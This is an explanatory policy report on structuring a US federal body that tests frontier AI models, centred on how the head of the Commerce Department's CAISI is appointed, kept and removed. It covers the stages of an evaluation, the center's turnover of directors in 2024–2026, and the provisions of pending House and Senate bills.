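# How to structure a federal body that tests frontier AI systems: appointing, keeping and removing its head

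## What would a federal AI testing body do, and what must be decided about its head?

A federal AI testing body is a government office that examines frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and reports its findings to the developers, other agencies and sometimes the public. The United States already has a small one in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

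No act of Congress establishes the office. Its head has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, and two directors took the job and left it in 2026. Some members of Congress want to establish the office in law, which would mean deciding who appoints the head, how long the head serves, and who may dismiss them. How much those choices matter depends on how much the head can influence a test.

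### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In late 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and described their procedure step by step in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model is long out of date, but any test of an unreleased model has to go through much the same stages.

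Testers first need access to the model. Developers provide unreleased systems under voluntary agreements, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted five developers with such agreements in May 2026. The level of access can vary widely. A survey form from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists several levels for outside testers. The lowest is the ordinary interface with its filters on. The higher levels are the same interface with the filters off, a "helpful-only" model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and an interface through which testers can train the model further. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff can then see what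 a model could do for someone who had got past its refusals.

A head who wanted to keep a developer happy could accept the filtered version, or a week of access when the staff had asked for a month, and the office could still truthfully announce that it had tested the model. The developer has leverage at this stage because it can walk away from a voluntary agreement, and the White House has leverage too. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that CAISI's announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website a week after it was published. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story.

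Next, someone chooses which hazards to test for. The o1 test covered three: help with cyberattacks, help with biological research that could serve harmful ends, and skill at software and AI development. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* sets out the new duties that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the office in June 2025. The list names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks" and adds the study of foreign models and of covert foreign influence through them. AI development is not among the examples, though the list does not forbid testing for it. The White House also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. One of the main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was how often models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

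An elected administration can properly set priorities for a government laboratory. But pressure leaves the least evidence at this stage, because if the head drops a hazard from the testing plan, there is no awkward result to suppress.

Then the staff run the tests. Much of the o1 work treated the model as an agent. Software gave it a task and a set of tools, turned each of its replies into a command, ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the result for the next step. The American cyber test used 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions. The model had ten attempts at each and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. Staff first tried the model on a smaller set of tasks, read the results by hand and fixed problems that were hurting its performance. They then did the full run, fixed the remaining faults they found and ran everything again. The repairs mattered because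 this version of o1 often had trouble calling its tools, which would have lowered its scores even if it had the underlying skill.

Effort of this kind can change a result considerably. NIST reported that in a joint exercise by several countries' institutes, Singapore's score for one model on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent after debugging, which put it close to the American and British figures. A head under pressure to find little could therefore keep every test but stop after the first run, and could plausibly blame the deadline, since testing time is always short. The o1 testers warned that they had spent far less on the model than a human expert would have cost, and that their results might understate what it could do.

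Someone must then interpret the scores. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of o1's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. The two institutes also compared o1 with older models. It solved 45 percent of the American cyber tasks at least once in ten tries, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. On a single try, o1 averaged 35 percent, against 30 percent. Both comparisons are correct, so whoever writes the summary decides whether to report a lead of ten points or five.

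Small differences in wording or arithmetic can have as large an effect. In the technical report, o1 ties the best comparison model at 46 percent on one level of the British cyber tasks, but in the plain-language summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, it trails at 36 percent. The most likely explanation is a mistake in one of the two documents, and someone who read only the summary would not notice the discrepancy.

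The choice of tests can also change the verdict. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models that were two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like an American model that was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which is a good safeguard against picking tests by their results but a weaker one against a head who can guess the results beforehand. And a politician can slant accurate numbers. Lutnick claimed that the earlier DeepSeek evaluation showed "American AI dominates." A head may well be pressed to judge a model harshly if it comes from a foreign rival or from an American company that is out of favor.

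The office next reports its findings to the developer and the rest of the government. OpenAI received the o1 findings before it released the model. Other agencies take part in evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. At this stage, a head can soften a finding or hold it back until after the launch. Even if the head reports everything promptly, it's possible that nobody will act on it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question only days earlier, yet its work seems to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

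Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that by November 2026 the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that someone will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. There is little evidence yet for either prediction.

The record of pressure is clearest for the last function, publication. In June 2026 administration officials, among them National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to the sources in Hindustan Times. CAISI was still publishing nothing in November. Senator Ted Budd had asked the White House to allow publication, though only "to the extent possible," and accepted that the NSA had a proper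 role. Budd (2026) argued that public findings help outside researchers build better tests, and that CAISI, in its reports on DeepSeek, had warned businesses away from insecure products.

That qualification is hard to avoid, because a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack can be useful to attackers. The British institute withheld its own biology findings on o1. A head who keeps a report secret may be acting responsibly or doing someone a favor, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. The developer may not publish the findings either. OpenAI's report on o1 mentions the government tests but leaves out their results.

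The halt in June came through an instruction and did not require dismissing the director. Protection from dismissal helps against such an instruction only if the head is willing to refuse it.

### What Congress has to decide about the head

The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how senior federal officials get their jobs and distinguishes two kinds of officer. The president must nominate a principal officer, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. An inferior officer works under a superior who is below the president, and Congress may let the president alone, the head of a department or a court make the appointment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress may also require Senate confirmation for an inferior officer.

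Where the body sits therefore affects who may appoint its head. A director inside NIST, under the NIST director and the commerce secretary, could be an inferior officer whom the secretary appoints. The head of a separate agency who answers directly to the president would be a principal officer. Lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI elsewhere in Commerce, making it a standalone agency within the department, or giving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. One reason is that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with finding fault with a leading industry's products.

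Congress can also set eligibility rules, such as requiring technical experience or barring people with money in the companies they would test. These two rules conflict, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them.

Another decision is how the head can be removed. Under at-will removal, a superior may dismiss the head for any reason or none. A for-cause rule permits dismissal only for stated reasons, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the power to appoint an official traditionally includes the power to remove them. A fixed term sets a number of years in office but does not by itself prevent earlier dismissal. If a law gives a director a five-year term without limiting removal, the director may have less job security than the term suggests.

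When a post falls vacant, an acting head fills it temporarily. CAISI has an acting head now, who also runs NIST. A statute has to cover vacancies as well as permanent appointments, because rules for choosing a permanent head do little good if an administration can leave the post empty and rely on an acting one.

A board is the main alternative to a single director. Its members can check one another, and a quorum rule (a minimum number present before the board may act) stops a few remaining members from acting alone. But a board is slower, and if the Senate declines to confirm new members, the board may be unable to act at all. That is a serious drawback for an office that may have a month or less to test each model.

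### Four levels of power

The remaining choice is what the body may do to a developer. There are four main levels.

The lowest level is voluntary testing and reporting, which is what CAISI does. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps to this level. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before they go to other trusted partners, and it disclaims any mandatory license or clearance. It also gives much of the work to people outside CAISI. The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)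 that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the main weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: major developers may decline to take part, and the review may be too short to find the danger.

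With compelled access, a developer would have to hand over its model for testing but could release it whatever the result. The developer could no longer threaten to withdraw from testing, but a head friendly to the developer could still ask for too little.

Licensing goes further because it requires a company to get permission before it acts. The body could license models, or it could license auditors, as in a draft House bill under which CAISI would license private organizations to audit frontier developers. A developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Under either kind of licensing, the head's decisions become worth a great deal of money to particular companies, which will lobby to influence them.

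The highest level is the power to order a company to stop a release or withdraw a model. In the closest American example, export controls in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline to comply, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. If Anthropic's account is right, the government took its strongest action to that point against a frontier model without giving the company written technical findings it could examine and answer.

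The head of a body with that power would face the most pressure, from the White House as much as from developers, and would seem to have the strongest claim to protection from dismissal. But Congress may be less able to provide that protection if it gives the body more power over developers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court tied the president's right to dismiss officials to the executive power they exercise, and issuing binding orders to private companies is a central example of that power.

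## What has happened to the heads of the existing federal testing center?

At least four people have run CAISI since February 2024, one of them as acting head. The longest stay was two days short of a year, and the shortest was four days.

| Head | Start | End | Time in post | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 7, 2024 | February 5, 2025 | 364 days | None reported |
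| Collin Burns | April 20, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 4 days | Past work at Anthropic, according to unnamed sources |
| Chris Fall | April 23, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 88 days | None given, though an unnamed Commerce official said the job was always temporary |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | July 20, 2026 | Still acting on November 8, 2026 | 111 days by then | |

The counts for Kelly and Fall start on the day their selection became public, so each may have served for slightly less time than the table shows. Raman's count starts on the day Fall's resignation was announced.

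### Four heads and a long gap

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo herself chose the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House, where she had advised President Biden on economic policy and helped write his executive order on AI. She was a lawyer, and Raimondo paired her with a chief technology officer from NIST, Elham Tabassi. During Kelly's year as director, the institute reached its first agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

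Kelly left 16 days after President Trump took office. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that she announced her departure on LinkedIn and called the institute's future bright. By then, Trump had revoked the Biden order that led to the institute's creation. There is no report that anyone forced her out, and a director so closely tied to the previous president would probably have expected to go.

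More than 14 months passed before Burns arrived, and it is unclear who was in charge for much of that time. Slides presented on June 10, 2025 (NIST, 2025) list seven officials in new or acting posts and describe the newly renamed center, but name no head for it. The center's work continued. Johnson writes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that early in the Trump administration the center began informally testing models with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, checking whether the models could hack or help with biological or nuclear weapons.

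Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He started at CAISI on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court after telling the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House learned that Burns had worked at Anthropic only after he got the CAISI job.

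*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a second version of events. Its sources, also unnamed, said that Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Both versions may be right about his status, since a new employee can still be onboarding on his fourth day, but they differ over who made the decision. If the Post is right, the White House bypassed the commerce secretary and the NIST director to remove an official who worked under them. Neither of Commerce's published statements mentions Anthropic.

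His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. Fall resigned on July 20. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official, again unnamed, who said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department gave no other explanation, and the president's spokesperson declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

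The explanation that Fall's appointment was temporary is possible but not very convincing. When Commerce announced his appointment in April, it called him "the next Director," praised his scientific leadership and gave no hint that he was filling in. Raman took office at NIST only on June 30, so his review of candidates can't have lasted more than about three weeks. Fall may instead have left because he had too little influence, but reports conflict on that point. NDTV described the center as sidelined in some of the administration's biggest AI decisions, whereas Johnson wrote that the White House had made the center's work a key way to judge which new models were a real advance.

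Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, is now both NIST director and acting head of CAISI. Commerce said in July that it expected to announce a permanent CAISI director in the coming weeks. Nearly sixteen weeks later, on November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center still had none. By then, Raman had been acting head for longer than Fall had been director. The NIST director would normally supervise the CAISI director, so the arrangement removes a layer of supervision. If the White House gives an improper instruction, one fewer person in the chain might object to it, and Raman also has the rest of NIST to run.

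### Closer to the White House

CAISI has no legal independence from the Commerce Department or the president, though its staff may have had some practical freedom in how they tested models. The Associated Press misleadingly calls it "an independent division" of the department. NIST's slides from 2025 state that the center "will continue to operate within NIST," and the same Associated Press story notes that the head of NIST is running it.

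White House involvement also predates the informal reporting that the Associated Press described in November. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story that CNA published on October 12, cites a report by the news website The Information. A senior Commerce official told the website that about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross is the national cyber director. That would date the invitation to around April, the month in which Burns arrived and left.

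The Information also reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment. The Associated Press did not name the White House office that wanted informal reports, so that request may be a looser version of this plan or a separate step. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials.

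There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. CAISI's apparent lack of influence over the June export controls is some evidence for this. CAISI could also use any extra money that White House backing brought. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which would put the British figure at around $80 million. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

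Kelly came straight from the White House, and under her the institute tested an unreleased American model and published much of what it found. Closeness to a president evidently doesn't have to end public reporting. But the president she served under wanted that work published, whereas CAISI stopped publishing after administration officials told it to. A patron can also be replaced. In November 2026 the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, so any CAISI officials who had been reporting to him would have had a new boss within weeks. Trump had supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to an unnamed person in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

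It is unclear exactly when the center stopped publishing. It was still publishing regularly in the spring, when it released its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. After the center was renamed in the autumn, its page on the NIST website listed an assessment of GLM-5.2 under news. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released that model on June 16, two weeks after the executive order that was the stated reason for the halt. Either the instruction to stop publishing came later in June than the order, or officials made an exception for this report. An exception would fit the White House's interest in evaluations of Chinese models, but nobody has confirmed one.

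### Other agencies with a share of the work

Even a secure and well-funded CAISI director would control only part of the government's testing. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, while Fall was director. According to Mondaq, the order addresses the government's own cyber defenses, early access to frontier models, and the prosecution of people who use AI for crime. The NSA has the most important role in testing, because its director decides which models the order covers.

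The test for coverage measures only cyber capabilities, so it would apparently exclude a model that was mediocre at cyberattacks but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. Because CAISI's duties include biological and chemical risks, its head could still ask a developer for access to such a model, but the order's framework would not support the request.

The Treasury Department coordinates a clearinghouse that finds, confirms and fixes software vulnerabilities. This work deals more with the flaws that AI models can exploit than with the models themselves. Treasury is probably involved partly because of its secretary, Scott Bessent. He had warned the White House about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of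 CISA, to issue binding instructions that speed up security improvements in civilian agencies. CISA's role is therefore mostly defensive, although its specialists helped interpret the o1 tests. CAISI also keeps a role in the testing framework, according to Reuters.

The June negotiations over Anthropic's models give some idea of how this works in practice. Commerce teams led the technical talks. The NSA, Cairncross, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Treasury's chief information officer also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source told Axios that this was far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical problem. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after almost three weeks, saying the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

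On October 4, Trump announced another group, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members Trump named: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Neither Lutnick nor Raman is on the list.

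The Force coordinates policy and has no announced role in testing models. Its job is to manage the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, among others. Its first task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and the Pentagon official on the Force frames model safety as a national security matter, to be handled with discretion and secrecy. His concern is fair, but it is too early to know how the Force will treat CAISI's findings.

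Congress could protect CAISI's director by law, but these other officials would remain as easy to dismiss as before. If the director refused to soften a finding, the White House could rely on the NSA's tests instead.

### Would legal protection have kept the directors in place?

Burns is the best example for supporters of a for-cause rule, because having once worked for a company that the president dislikes is not inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If he had formally taken office under such a rule, and the courts had upheld it, the White House would have struggled to justify dismissing him. But officials who know that they can't easily remove a director have a strong reason to check a candidate's résumé first. If a for-cause rule had been in place in April 2026, Burns would most likely never have been offered the job. Congress could decide in advance whether recent work for a developer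 disqualifies a candidate, but it would need an eligibility rule to do so, separate from any rule on removal.

Fall's case supports no firm conclusion. If Commerce hired him as a stopgap, a fixed term might have led it to look for a longer-serving director from the start. If he quit because nobody listened to him, neither a term nor a removal rule would have made him stay. Kelly might have used legal protection to remain through the change of president, but there is no sign that she wanted to.

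None of CAISI's four heads had protection from removal, so its history provides no comparison with a protected director in the same job. With no statute to prevent it, the administration could change the leadership quickly, and Commerce announced Fall on the day Burns left. The same administration also left the post without a permanent head for a long time. A removal rule would not have fixed this, because it protects a director only after one has been appointed.

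## What do the bills before Congress say about the head?

The main bills in Congress would give federal AI testing a firmer legal basis but leave the head about as easy to dismiss as now. Three House texts provide for a head, and all three let the commerce secretary choose that person without a Senate vote. None appears to set a fixed term or limit dismissal.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads all three proposals. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write CAISI into law under a slightly different name. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, which its sponsors released for comment before introducing a bill. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) came out of that draft and would regulate the companies that build frontier AI. In the table, "none reported" means accounts of the draft mention no such rule.

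| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Director | Director | Under secretary for AI security |
| Who appoints | Commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Senate role | None | None | None |
| Qualifications | Relevant experience, in general terms | None reported | None |
| Fixed term | None | None reported | None |
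| Removal rule | None | None reported | None |
| Location | NIST | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Money | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | No appropriation |
| Main powers | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing and oversight of developers' auditors | Making rules and licensing auditors |
| Publication | Optional for the director | None reported | Developers publish redacted audit reports |
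| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years for the rules on developers | None |

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee almost certainly approved its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, which replaces the bill's entire wording. Roll Call does not identify the version, but it reports $20 million a year, a cap on technical experts, and a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, all of which match the substitute. The name alone is weak evidence, because a House Science Committee (2026) draft of June 16 already used it.

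Under the substitute, the commerce secretary would appoint the center's director, "acting through" an under secretary, apparently the one who runs NIST. The secretary would have three months to make the first appointment. The substitute sets no deadline for replacing that director and has no rule about acting heads, so the NIST director could run the center alone for months, as Raman has done since July.

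The secretary must ensure that the director "has the experience and is qualified to provide advice and leadership." That standard is very loose. It doesn't require technical training or add to the ordinary federal ethics rules on financial ties to developers. Burns would probably have met it, but so would many people who had never tested a model. The bill has no removal rule, so the usual one would apply and the secretary could dismiss the director for any reason.

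The bill does strengthen the director in other ways. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy without going through Commerce. These provisions are useful for an office with as little apparent influence as CAISI, although including the director in the process wouldn't oblige other officials to heed the director's advice.

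The director would also have a large say in what the center tests. The bill covers AI systems with "national or economic security implications" and leaves the precise definition to the NIST under secretary, acting through the director and in coordination with other agencies. It mentions cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. However, the director may evaluate any AI system that he or she considers relevant. The director could therefore widen or narrow the testing considerably without breaking the law.

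Publication would remain optional. The director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate," so the halt that began in 2026 could continue. A director who wanted to publish could argue that Congress had given the decision to the director, not the White House. Lawyers disagree about how far a superior may dictate a decision that a statute assigns to a subordinate, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss at will is unlikely to press the argument hard.

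The center could not publish information that a developer had shared with the director unless the developer consented. It is unclear whether this covers only what a company hands over, such as internal documents, or also what the staff discover by testing the company's model. If it covers both, a developer could block publication of a bad result. The center would then also be freer to publish on DeepSeek's models than on OpenAI's, because CAISI can download many Chinese models without asking anyone.

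The bill also bars any federal, state, local or tribal government from using shared information to regulate the developer's related activities, presumably to make companies less afraid of cooperating. But if a company's own files showed that its model was dangerous, the Commerce Department might be unable to rely on them for an order like the one it issued against Anthropic's models in June. The director would also have no regulatory or enforcement power.

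The $20 million a year would be double what Congress gave the center for fiscal 2026. But it is only an authorization, which permits later spending and provides no money itself. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also said he supported an increase.

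Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 on technical experts. The secretary could pay these experts up to the vice president's salary, which would help with recruitment. But the cap is poorly drafted, because it applies to appointments "under this subsection," which also covers the center's ordinary employees. Read literally, it would limit the entire staff to 15, which is surely not what the committee intended.

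The whole section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in early 2027, the center would lose its legal basis in early 2032, partway through the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. The expiry date would oblige Congress to look at the center again, but a director who published harsh findings would know that the companies concerned could soon lobby against renewal.

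This design is modest partly because Obernolte sees CAISI mainly as a supplier of tools. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte*, he describes an agency that builds a "regulatory toolbox" for the regulators of particular industries, such as the Food and Drug Administration, which already decides on AI in medical devices. An office that only wrote testing methods would have less need for an independent head. But H.R. 9363 would also require the director to evaluate individual companies' models, and those evaluations would probably attract at least as much pressure as CAISI's do now.

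### A powerful official created in a definition

The Great American AI Act draft, which Obernolte released on June 4 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have given CAISI much more to do. According to Trahan's office, it would have placed CAISI in the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the secretary. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the center would have overseen binding duties on large developers, including outside audits every six months.

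The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on July 23, keeps those duties in revised form but does not keep CAISI. The sponsors' account of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), never mentions CAISI. The bill gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates this post in item 21 of its list of definitions, which gives the official's title and adds "who shall be appointed by the Secretary."

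The under secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations. The first would set minimum standards for the safety plans that large developers must publish. The second would set rules for licensing the private organizations that check the largest developers. The third would define which changes to a model or a safety plan trigger further duties. The under secretary would also receive reports of serious incidents and decide whether to grant or revoke those organizations' licenses.

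The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The under secretary could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them below the levels set in the Act. A head friendly to the industry could therefore release some developers from their duties, while a stricter successor could at most restore the original thresholds. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

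The strongest power stays with the commerce secretary, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means, roughly, a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last up to 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. This procedure would answer much of Anthropic's complaint about the June export controls.

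A private verifier that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary rather than the under secretary, so an under secretary who wanted to protect a developer could not withhold the report. But an under secretary who thought a model was dangerous could stop it only by persuading the secretary, who could also dismiss the under secretary at will.

There are two main objections to creating the post this way. The first is that the president nominates the other under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them, but this under secretary would write binding rules for some of the world's richest companies before any senator had a chance to question them. The second is that the bill does not set up an office or appropriate money for one, though it gives some limited power to collect fees. Within about six months, the secretary would need to find an under secretary,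 who would then need to hire staff, consult the public and finish three major regulations. CAISI, by contrast, already has staff and a record of testing models.

The short deadline is also the best argument for letting the secretary make the appointment, since a confirmation fight could use up the whole 180 days. The change from the June draft may be smaller than it looks, because the secretary would also have appointed CAISI's director under that draft. The sponsors may have given the post a grander title without thinking much about what such a title usually entails.

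*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes statements from all six members who introduced the bill, but none of them defends the choice or mentions the under secretary. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill "not perfect" but doesn't say what he would change.

The definition may be unfinished. Several cross-references in the bill point to lettered subsections of the definitions, such as "subsection (l)," but the definitions are numbered. The sponsors evidently renumbered the list late and didn't correct the rest of the text. They could still add a proper section on the office.

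### Other proposals

Four senators from both parties reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. The bill would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and performance benchmarks, and it would set up testbeds with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* mentions no provision on who would lead CAISI. An earlier version of the bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but went no further.

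The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. The bill puts the energy secretary in charge and does not appear to create a separate director. The Senate confirms the secretary, but the president can dismiss the secretary at will, so the president would have at least as much control over the program as over CAISI.

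A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, would also make testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. Developers generally could not release a model until they had carried out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

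That bill needs no new head, because the NSA already has one. It would give the NSA's director far more power over developers than CAISI's director has ever had, and leave CAISI with no obvious part in the most important tests. The NSA's habits of secrecy would also make publication less likely.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill deals with emergencies and would not create a testing office, but its sponsor, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

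The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a 2024 bill that predates all of these, provided for a dedicated office with real authority, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. It also covered oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing infrastructure. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. H.R. 9363 had made the most progress, but it was still waiting for a full House vote in mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and does not appear to have had one since. Obernolte had hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December.

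The FRONTIER Act was at an earlier stage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and no later action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September, while Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

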